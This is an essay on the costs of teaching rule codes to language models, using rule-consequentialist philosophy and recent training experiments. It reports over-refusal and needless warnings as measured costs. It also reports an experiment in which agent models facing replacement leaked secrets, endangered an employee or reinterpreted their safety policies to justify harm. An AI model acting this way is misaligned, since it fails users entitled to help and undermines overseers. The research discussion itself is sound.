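The rule's net value is 1,050 units. Suppose the developer's research team reports a "safety tax" of 900 units, defined as everything users lose because the model no longer answers questions it used to answer well. This includes the engineers' loss of 200. If the developer subtracts the tax and the training costs from the compliance effects, it counts the engineers' loss twice and gets 850. If it then subtracts 400 for over-refusal as a separate side effect, it also counts the airbag questions twice and gets 450. Either wrong figure would make a rival rule worth 900 units look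 better than this one.

The engineers' loss is real and may be a good reason to write an exception into the rule. A better way of teaching the same rule could reduce the other two losses but not this one, because here the model is doing what the rule requires.

Benchmark scores can make correct refusals look like lost ability. If a chemistry test includes questions that the rule forbids the model to answer, a correct refusal gets the same zero as a wrong answer. The term "safety tax" adds to the confusion, because some researchers use it for lost ability and others for refusals. Before totaling the lost answers, a developer should sort them into intended refusals, unintended refusals and errors.

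### Robustness and half-learned rules

Similarly, robustness loss is an internalization cost when the model makes new errors on other tasks, but not when it gives in to a persistent user, which is a failure to follow the rule. These failures already lower the 2,000 in the ledger's first row, so subtracting them again as a robustness loss would count them twice.

A model can internalize a code and still lapse occasionally. But if it lapses more often under pressure than the target allows, the developer has not finished teaching it, and the training figure so far measures what it took to reach a weaker result.

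Paulson's account adds a cost that comes from incomplete learning. He conjectures that most adults still have to talk themselves into doing the right thing in many situations. A model that complies only after reasoning at length about the rule has a similar burden, which developers can measure by counting the extra tokens. Unlike the cost of training, this cost recurs in every conversation where the model needs that reasoning.

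### Is testing part of the teaching?

Suppose two developers give identical models identical training, and only one of them tests the result. The two models are equally honest. The developer who ran the tests has spent more, but the extra money bought knowledge about the model. Hooker counts the costs of getting a code internalized, so on this view testing isn't one of them.

That seems hasty for tests that guide training. A teacher examines pupils partly to find out what to teach next, and a developer who finds that a checkpoint still betrays confidences can add examples to correct it. Without the test, the model would end up less honest. Smith also counts the costs of maintaining a code as part of its value, and it's hard to maintain a code without checking whether people still follow it.

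The final check before release is a harder case because it doesn't change the model, but some of the code's benefits may depend on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists assurance among the important consequences of a community's accepting a set of rules, and Driver reports that Hooker looks for rules whose publicity would have good consequences. People can learn to trust their neighbours by living beside them for years, but the users of a new model have much less evidence until someone has tested it. An estimate that counts users' trust as a benefit of the code should also subtract the cost of the testing that justifies that trust.

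Tests that guide training are therefore internalization costs. The final check is better described as a cost of being able to rely on the model, and should be listed separately in the code's total cost. This cost can affect the choice of code. Askell and colleagues note that clear rules make violations easier to identify, while good judgement is harder to evaluate. A code that relies on judgement might therefore produce better behaviour but lose some of that advantage because it needs more testing.

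### Guilt, temptation and the model's welfare

Some costs that philosophers list for people have no known counterpart in a model. Guilt is the clearest example. A model can write a remorseful apology, but this is poor evidence that it feels guilt, because its training data includes many human apologies.

It is less clear which measure matches temptation. In people, much of temptation comes from caring mostly about themselves. A model may have habits that conflict with a rule, for instance because earlier training rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means. The training costs already include the effort of overcoming those habits. Nobody knows whether models also have something like the strain that a tempted person feels.

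Hooker's requirement covers costs to anyone whose well-being matters, so models' losses count too if models can be well or badly off. That depends partly on what well-being is, and the encyclopedia describes several theories. On hedonism, well-being consists of pleasure minus pain, so a model without feelings has none. On the desire-fulfilment theory, a person benefits when her desires are fulfilled even if she never finds out, so a system with desires but no feelings might benefit too. According to Driver, Hooker favours an objective-list theory, on which certain goods make a life go well, typically knowledge, achievement, friendship, autonomy and pleasure. A model may seem to have knowledge and achievement, though one can doubt whether they benefit something that experiences nothing.

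The desire-fulfilment theory has an odd result here because training might create the desires. If a developer trained a model to want to keep confidences, and that want were a real desire, the model would benefit every time it kept one, so teaching it the rule would be good for the model.

Hooker's theory uses expected value, so doubt about whether a model has well-being doesn't justify counting its cost as zero. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has any well-being, and that holding the code would then lower it by 0.001 units in each conversation. Over a billion conversations, the expected cost is 10,000 units. This cost recurs wherever the model runs, so copying the model doesn't reduce the cost per conversation. If holding the code instead raised the model's well-being by the same amount, the expected benefit would be 10,000 units. Because there is no reliable way to choose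 the probability, size or even sign of this effect, a developer should list it separately as unknown, so that readers don't take the total to be complete.

### Converting the rest into well-being

Training and testing costs convert easily into money. The value of that money in well-being depends on how it would otherwise have been used and who would have benefited. The encyclopedia gives the example of a person with ten bicycles whose neighbour has none. Giving the neighbour one probably helps her more than it hurts the owner. For the same reason, losing a dollar of profit usually hurts a wealthy shareholder less than being denied a dollar's worth of help hurts someone who can't afford a doctor.

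Lost revenue needs particular care because a payment is a transfer between the user and the company. If a user cancels a $20 subscription because the model keeps refusing her questions, the company loses $20 and she keeps $20. The net loss is the value of the service to her minus the cost of providing it, and some of that may already be counted under refused questions.

We can convert benchmark points and refusal rates into expected harm only by roughly estimating how often people run into the problem and how much it hurts them. According to the encyclopedia, calculations of expected good will often be "quite impressionistic and imprecise", but we can still hope to make some informed judgements about the likely consequences of different rules. Some quantities, such as how often the model refuses harmless questions, are easier to measure than the turmoil of a child internalizing a rule.

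When Hooker counts the cost of teaching rules about aid, he includes what learning them costs the poor as well as the rich. Hooker and Fletcher explain that he takes the basic moral rules to be the same for everyone. The rule about helping those in greater need applies when a rich person can help a poor one, and *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* adds that it also applies when a poor person can help another poor person, or even a rich one. So the poor have to learn it too.

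A similar reason applies to language models, though not the same one, because a model's users are not its pupils. The model applies its code in every conversation, so the side effects reach people who pay nothing or who live in countries that bring the company little revenue. A developer who measured over-refusal only among business customers would miss part of the cost, just as a philosopher would by counting only the cost of teaching morality to the rich.

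Giving priority to the worst off can change which teaching method costs least. Suppose one method uses expensive, carefully written data. Well-off people lose 100 units under it, and the worst-off users lose 20. Under a cheaper method, well-off people lose 40 units, but the worst-off users lose 60 because it causes more refusals. Without priority, the cheaper method is better, with a total cost of 100 against 120. If losses to the worst off count double, the expensive method is better, with a total of 140 against 160.

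According to the encyclopedia, a serious worry is that nobody has a non-arbitrary way to choose such a weight. The developer doesn't have to choose one. In this example, the two recipes are equal when losses to the worst off count 1.5 times as much as other losses. If the developer reports that figure, readers who favour a higher or lower weight can see which recipe they should prefer.

### Can the notion apply to something that isn't human?

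A critic could say that applying this concept to language models stretches it too far. Driver notes that Hooker's theory takes account of the cognitive and affective limitations of the people who internalize the code. Hooker sets aside future generations for whom some new development has made complex or demanding codes much easier to internalize, and the ability to copy a trained mind would surely be such a development. Paulson allows that there may be an abstract and "dispassionate" way of grasping rules, which he associates with chess programs, but he doesn't think people grasp rules that way. On this view, internalization cost means the cost of shaping a human conscience, so the cost of training a language model is not an example of it.

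The critic is right that the list of costs has to change, but rule consequentialists have a reason for counting internalization costs that doesn't depend on the learner being human. A code's benefits have to be worth what people give up to get it adopted. Someone who can't get an answer about airbags because of how the model learned its rule has lost something, whether or not the model has a conscience.

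The objection does limit what the measurements can establish. If a very demanding code were easy to teach to a model, that wouldn't show that such codes are easy to teach to people, because the model might have had no self-interest to overcome. Even the word "demanding" may not apply to models in the same way. Sauchelli considers whether human nature could help determine what counts as demanding for a moral theory, and finds significant challenges to the idea. If the idea is right, we would need some other standard for a model.

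The best code for models may also differ from the best code for people. A model can learn a long list of exceptions that few children would remember, and one round of training can serve millions of users. Costs measured in models can therefore help developers decide which rules to teach their models, but they can't replace the missing figures for human moral education.

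## Can the costs of different rule codes be compared?

To choose between two codes, a developer could train one copy of a model on each and compare the resources the training required and what else it changed in the model. Researchers have run several experiments that use the same model with different codes. Most of these researchers wanted to know how well the model would follow each code, so they measured the resources and other changes only partly or not at all.

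### One model, several codes

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which a model trains on synthetic documents about its model spec. They wrote two specs that give different reasons for the same taste in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec bases it on a preference for affordable things, and the other on a preference for American things. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on the affordability spec went on to prefer cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the other endorsed pro-American positions on politics. Neither the number of fine-tuning examples nor a test about cheese would have revealed this difference.

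In another experiment, Li and colleagues compared three specs built on the same five rules. One only stated the rules, one explained the values behind them, and one divided them into many subrules, which made it as long as the version with explanations. The researchers trained Qwen models on the same number of tokens for each spec, then tested them as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and have a chance to leak secrets or endanger an employee. Models trained on either longer spec misbehaved less than models trained on the bare rules. They were also less likely to reinterpret their own safety policies to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation was 20 per cent with the bare rules, 12 per cent with subrules and 2 per cent with explanations.

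This experiment fixed the amount of training, so it measures how much of each spec the models learned, which is what Mulgan's version of rule consequentialism would require. It suggests that models would need more training on the bare rules to reach the same result, but it doesn't show how much more. Hooker might also deny that the bare and explained rules are different codes. They require the same conduct, so the explanations could count as part of the teaching.

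*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten codes, each made up of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's Model Spec. The researchers taught each code to three models. For every code, AI agents searched for requests that would provoke a violation. The researchers paired each violating answer with a compliant one and trained the model to prefer the compliant answer. A separate model scored compliance from 0 to 1 on tests written for that code. The table gives the scores before and after training for three of the codes.

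| Code | Training pairs | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 466 | 0.52 → 0.66 | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.86 → 0.99 |
| 2 | 277 | 0.80 → 0.84 | 0.73 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| 4 | 530 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.94 |
| Average of all ten | 570 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.83 → 0.92 |

Compliance rose in all 30 combinations of code and model, but a code that was hard for one model could be easy for another. After training on Code 1, Llama had its lowest score, while Qwen and gpt-oss had nearly their highest. Ranking the ten codes by final score gives almost the same order for Qwen and gpt-oss (a rank correlation of 0.96), but Llama's order has little relation to either (about −0.2).

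The training data cost about 4 cents a pair, or $11 to $28 per code. These sums don't measure each code's alignment burden, because Wang and colleagues did not look for the smallest dataset each code would need to reach a common target.

The researchers tested three models for side effects on three general benchmarks. No model's score fell on any benchmark after training on any of the codes, and most scores rose. These gains may not come from the rules, because the training also included about 4,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, and the researchers compared the trained models with the originals rather than with models trained on those examples alone. The differences between codes were small. Qwen's scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions, ranged from 15.3 to 20.3 per cent. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/59, so this is probably a difference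 of three questions.

### Two constitutions with almost the same benchmark scores

Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, trained two copies of the pretrained Mistral-7B, each on a different constitution of ten principles. They derived one constitution only from people's choices between pairs of answers, and the other also from the reasons people gave for their choices and general statements about how AI should behave. On MMLU, the model trained on the choices-only constitution scored 62.1 per cent and the other scored 62.4. On BBQ, a test of social bias, their accuracy was 42.7 and 42.3 per cent. They differed much more on 100 harmful prompts, where the choices-only model made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 per cent of its answers and the other did so in 11 per cent.

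The published tables have no scores for the model before training, so they don't show how much ability either constitution cost. They do show the difference between the two, because the starting score cancels out:

(start − score after A) − (start − score after B) = score after B − score after A

The difference on MMLU is 0.33 points. Each score has a standard error of 0.38 points, so if the errors are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 1.4 points, which is wide enough to include a real difference of one point.

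A bigger gap in the evidence is that Bell and colleagues did not measure how fully each model had learned its own constitution. The prompts tested for harmfulness, which only one constitution emphasized. If the model trained on that constitution learned it well and the other only half learned its own, their similar MMLU scores would not mean the two codes cost the same.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an older experiment that controlled the training more tightly. The researchers trained one model on a constitution published by Anthropic and another on one compiled from the proposals and votes of about 1,100 Americans, with the same data, settings, number of steps and random seeds. The models scored 72.4 and 72.3 per cent on MMLU and 85.2 and 85.6 per cent on school mathematics. The model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested.

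The researchers also limited the public's constitution to 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's, partly to make training more likely to succeed. This removed code length as a likely reason for the costs to differ. They left measuring adherence to the constitutions for later work.

### General principles and moral theories

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues compared a detailed constitution with a principle that was roughly "do what's best for humanity". They did three reinforcement learning runs that differed only in the model that scored the answers. Each run started from the same 175-billion-parameter model and trained on the same prompts for 500 steps.

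The copy trained on the general principle alone grew evasive after about 250 steps and became steadily less helpful. The researchers trained another copy after adding human ratings of helpfulness to the data behind the scores. That copy stayed helpful and was nearly as harmless as the one trained on the detailed constitution. Without this extra run, the evasiveness would have looked like a cost of the principle, even though changing the training setup was enough to prevent it.

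The general principle resembles the rule in Hooker's example, "maximize the good, impartially considered", and takes very few bits to state, but smaller models had trouble learning it. Kundu and colleagues trained scoring models of five sizes to reject answers that expressed a desire for things such as power or survival. With the general principle, only the largest model did this well. Comparing the two codes on a smaller model could therefore have given a very different result.

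Other researchers have taught models whole moral theories. *MoralReason* (2025) reports training models with the same reinforcement learning method to be either utilitarians or deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. On dilemmas unlike the training data, the utilitarian model's agreement with its theory rose from about 0.21 to 0.96, and the deontological model's from about 0.21 to 0.66. Utilitarianism was apparently easier to teach with this method, but the two scores measure agreement with different theories. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes a similar design, in which GPT-4o learned either rational or moral preferences from a small set of choices in an economic game.

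In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three models eleven personas, including a loving one, a sarcastic one and one devoted to the flourishing of humanity. Each persona had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. They report little or no effect on general ability. They used 12,000 transcripts for every persona in the final stage, so their results can't show whether one persona needs more data than another.

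Their results also suggest that differences between starting models may fade with training. They ranked about 150 traits by how readily each model adopted them. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 afterwards. Wang and colleagues found no such similarity between Llama and the other two models in which codes were hardest, but they used lighter training and different tests.

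Wang et al., Kundu et al. and Maiya et al. measured both adherence and some side effects. The *MoralReason* scores and the comparison of the three specs concern adherence, while the two pairs of constitutions provide evidence about side effects but not adherence. None of these results shows how much training each code needed to reach a common target.

### Why a common target is hard to set

Suppose two models each break their code in 1 per cent of tests. One has learned never to threaten anyone and is tested on ordinary conversations, where few people would be tempted to. The other has learned to notice when a user is in danger and is tested on long conversations with faint clues. The second model has done something much harder, although the violation rates are equal.

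Scores on the ten codes assembled by Wang and colleagues are hard to compare because each code had its own test. Qwen's final score was 1.00 on Code 3 and 0.79 on Code 2. Code 2 may be harder to learn, or the agents may have written harder questions for it. Scores before training help a little. Qwen had already scored 0.97 on Code 3, so training raised that score by only 0.03.

Even tests with the same name can differ. The three starting models in this experiment scored between 12 and 14 per cent on IFEval, while the smaller models in the alignment pretraining experiment by Tice and colleagues scored about 62 per cent. A gap this large suggests the two teams used different questions or scored them differently, so IFEval scores are not a sound basis for comparing codes between the two experiments.

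The training recipe can matter more than the code. When Li and colleagues added 41 million tokens of documents about the spec, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times less fine-tuning data to reach a similar rate of misbehaviour. Qwen3-32B needed 60 or 10 times less, depending on whether the fine-tuning examples included the model's reasoning. These factors don't count the 41 million added tokens, and they come from one training seed. Still, if one code seemed to need ten times as many examples as another, a better recipe could reverse the order.

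Training both codes with the same recipe favours whichever code the recipe suits better. To compare the lowest costs of two codes, a developer would have to look for a good recipe for each, just as Smith's teachers choose a method to suit their code. Canale's pilot used a single training method for each fault, so a difference between two faults in his results may partly reflect the methods.

The training recipe includes the order of training, which can change the result, as it did for the models that learned two kinds of refusal. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), on teaching models compassion, suggests that what a model learns last may have a stronger effect, but that mixing the same material into all of pretraining might work even better than that. If a developer teaches honesty last in one code and kindness last in another, the model trained on the first code may be more honest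 only because of the order.

### Why the costs of single rules don't add up to the cost of a code

Adding up the costs of individual rules doesn't reliably give the cost of a whole code, because training on one rule can help or hinder the learning of another, just as the bits needed for two rules can overlap or conflict. Suppose honesty takes 10 million tokens to teach and a duty of aid takes 8 million. Teaching both might take 12 million if both rely on the habit of attending to what the user needs, or 25 million if the model keeps telling comforting lies to people in distress and needs many examples to stop.

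The number of tokens a rule adds therefore depends on the rest of the code. In the first case, the duty of aid adds 2 million tokens to a code that already includes honesty, and in the second it adds 15 million. A separate experiment would give a figure of 8 million.

*C3AI* (2025) describes a method that selected 15 of Anthropic's 58 constitutional principles for training. To find out how much the shorter list reduces the cost of internalization, a developer would have to train on both lists, because some of the other 43 principles may overlap with the 15 and add almost nothing to the cost.

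The benefit of a code may not equal the sum of the benefits of its rules either. When Bell and colleagues showed 51 people their two constitutions in full, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons and values, and 10 preferred the other. A separate group of 50 rated the principles one at a time and showed no significant preference for those of either constitution. People's approval of a code isn't the same as its value, but this result is a reason not to judge a code by its separate rules.

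### Does the theory need a ranking or a number?

If one code has greater benefits than another and also costs less, a rule consequentialist can tell that it is better without knowing how much less it costs. If the code with greater benefits costs more, the rule consequentialist needs to know the extra cost in the same unit as the extra benefit, as in the encyclopedia's example of Codes A and B.

Someone comparing two codes doesn't need to know the full cost of either, because any cost they share cancels out. If both codes contain the same rule against threats, and teaching it causes the same loss of ability in each, the size of that loss doesn't affect the comparison.

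She may not need an exact figure for the extra cost either. If Code B has 30 units more benefit, knowing that its extra cost is between 5 and 20 units is enough to choose it. If the range were 20 to 40, the better choice would be uncertain. Because Hooker's theory uses expected value, she should then go by her best estimate, but she would also have a reason to look for more evidence.

Comparing total value also makes a common target less important. Under Smith's optimum-rate theory, for example, the two codes can have different levels of acceptance. A model might break Code A in 1 per cent of relevant situations and Code B in 3 per cent, and the harm from those violations would lower each code's benefits. The developer would have to estimate that harm, but would not have to decide whether 1 per cent on one test is the same achievement as 3 per cent on another.

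Those estimates can be difficult even when everyone complies. Smith imagines three factories on a river that stays healthy if at most one of them discharges its waste. A code tells each owner to discharge if both of the others do, to burn the waste if exactly one of the others discharges, and to discharge if neither does. Everyone obeys the code if all three discharge, which pollutes the river, but also if one discharges and two burn, which keeps it healthy. Universal acceptance of the code is compatible with both outcomes, so Smith concludes that the code has no determinate expected value.

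She regards this as fatal to every version of rule utilitarianism that relies on such conditional rules. For language models, the problem could arise with a duty of aid that applies only when nobody else is helping, since several AI agents might each wait for the others to act. A developer could run several copies together and record how often each pattern occurs. That would give an estimate for those copies in that setting, but it would not show that acceptance of the code alone determines the outcome.

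### Two codes, one with a limited duty of aid

Suppose a developer is choosing between two codes for a general assistant. The Basic Code forbids lies, threats and breaches of confidence. The Aid Code adds a limited duty of aid. If a conversation suggests that someone is in serious danger, the model must explain how to get help, even if nobody asked.

The developer trains copies of the same starting model on each code and finds that neither code does better on every measure. The Aid Code takes more training and testing, and its model gives slightly more wrong answers. That model also gives needless warnings, for example to a novelist writing about a shipwreck, but it refuses fewer harmless requests, perhaps because it has practised being useful in delicate situations. The table compares the two codes per 10,000 conversations, counting a needless warning as 1 unit of harm. All the figures are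 invented.

| Cost | Basic Code | Aid Code | Extra cost of the Aid Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training and testing | 2 units | 3 units | 1 |
| New wrong answers, at 2 units each | 20 | 24 | 8 |
| Needless warnings, at 1 unit each | 4 | 45 | 41 |
| Harmless requests refused, at *r* units each | 60 | 35 | −25*r* |

The extra cost of the Aid Code is 50 − 25*r*, where *r* is how bad a refusal is relative to a needless warning. The Aid Code costs 25 units more when *r* is 1, the same when *r* is 2, and 25 units less when *r* is 3. More precise measurements of the model would not remove this dependence on *r*, because *r* depends on how much refusals and warnings matter to people.

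Suppose the duty of aid does 30 units of good per 10,000 conversations, after subtracting any inconvenience it requires. The Aid Code is better overall if 30 is greater than 50 − 25*r*, that is, when *r* is above 0.8. Someone who sets *r* at 1 and someone who sets it at 3 disagree about which code costs more, but both should choose the Aid Code. They could disagree about the choice only if one of them thought a refusal was less than 0.8 times as bad as a needless warning.

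Some comparisons need no weights. Suppose a third code has an unlimited duty of aid, which tells the model to look for ways to help distant strangers in every conversation. Its share of training and testing is 5 units, and it leads to 30 new wrong answers, 200 needless warnings and 50 refusals. All four figures are higher than for the Aid Code, so this code costs more whatever the weights are. It might still be the better code if its benefits were large enough. It can't be ranked against the Basic Code without weights, because it leads to fewer refusals (50 instead of 60) but its other three figures are higher.

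The comparison is also subject to measurement error. The Aid Code reduced refusals by 25 per 10,000 conversations in the trial, but suppose the true reduction could be anywhere from 10 to 40. If *r* is 1, the extra cost is between 10 and 40 units, so it could be more or less than the benefit of 30. If *r* is 3, the extra cost is at most 20 units, so the Aid Code is better across the whole range. Whether a larger trial is worth paying for therefore depends partly on the weights.

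### A study that would give comparable figures

To compare these two codes, researchers would train one set of copies of a single checkpoint on the whole Basic Code and another on the whole Aid Code. They would train a third set, the controls, on the same prompts with ordinary answers. They would then repeat everything with a checkpoint from another model family, since the two codes may rank differently on Llama than on Qwen.

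Researchers would put equal effort into finding a training recipe for each code. For example, they could try 20 recipes per code, varying the data, the methods and the order of the rules. At least one recipe should mix all the rules from the start, and at least one should teach the duty of aid last. The study should report the cost of the search as well as the cost of the best recipe. It should also report the results of using one recipe unchanged for both codes, because a developer with little money for tuning may care more about that comparison.

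Every trained model would take every test, whichever code it was trained on. Testing the copies trained on the Basic Code on the emergencies would show how often a model offers help when its code includes no duty to help. The tests should leave the rules out of the prompt and include cases where the rules conflict, such as a user who admits in confidence that he plans to hurt someone. The same people should write the tests for all the rules, using the same procedure, and the final tests should contain situations that were not used to choose the recipe.

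Each code needs several training runs, and the number depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the seed for safety training added an error of about 2 percentage points to a model's failure rate. If that figure applied here, eight runs per code would give about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 2.8 points. Detecting a difference of 1 point would take about 63 runs per code.

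The researchers should also train with several amounts of data, because a single amount might favour one code. They could then plot the violation rate and each side effect against the amount of training. A follower of Hooker could read off the costs at a fixed target, while a follower of Smith could look for the point where each code does the most good. The study needs 240 runs to cover two codes and a control with two starting models, five amounts of data and eight seeds. The recipe search adds 120 runs if the control also gets its 20 trials.

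The researchers should record improvements, such as the fall in refusals in the example, as negative costs, and report each change relative to both the starting model and the control. They should also publish the raw counts of refusals, warnings and wrong answers so that readers can apply their own weights.

A study of this size is realistic only for fairly small models. Developers could check whether the codes' order by cost changes with model size with a few runs on larger ones. The results of Kundu and colleagues give some reason to expect that it sometimes will, especially when one code relies on a general principle and the other on specific rules.

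The best recipe in the study might not be the best possible one, so the measured cost of each code is only an upper bound on its lowest cost, like the length of the shortest known program for a rule. If someone finds a much better way to teach one of the codes, their ranking by cost could change. For a developer who has to train a model now, the relevant costs are those of existing recipes.
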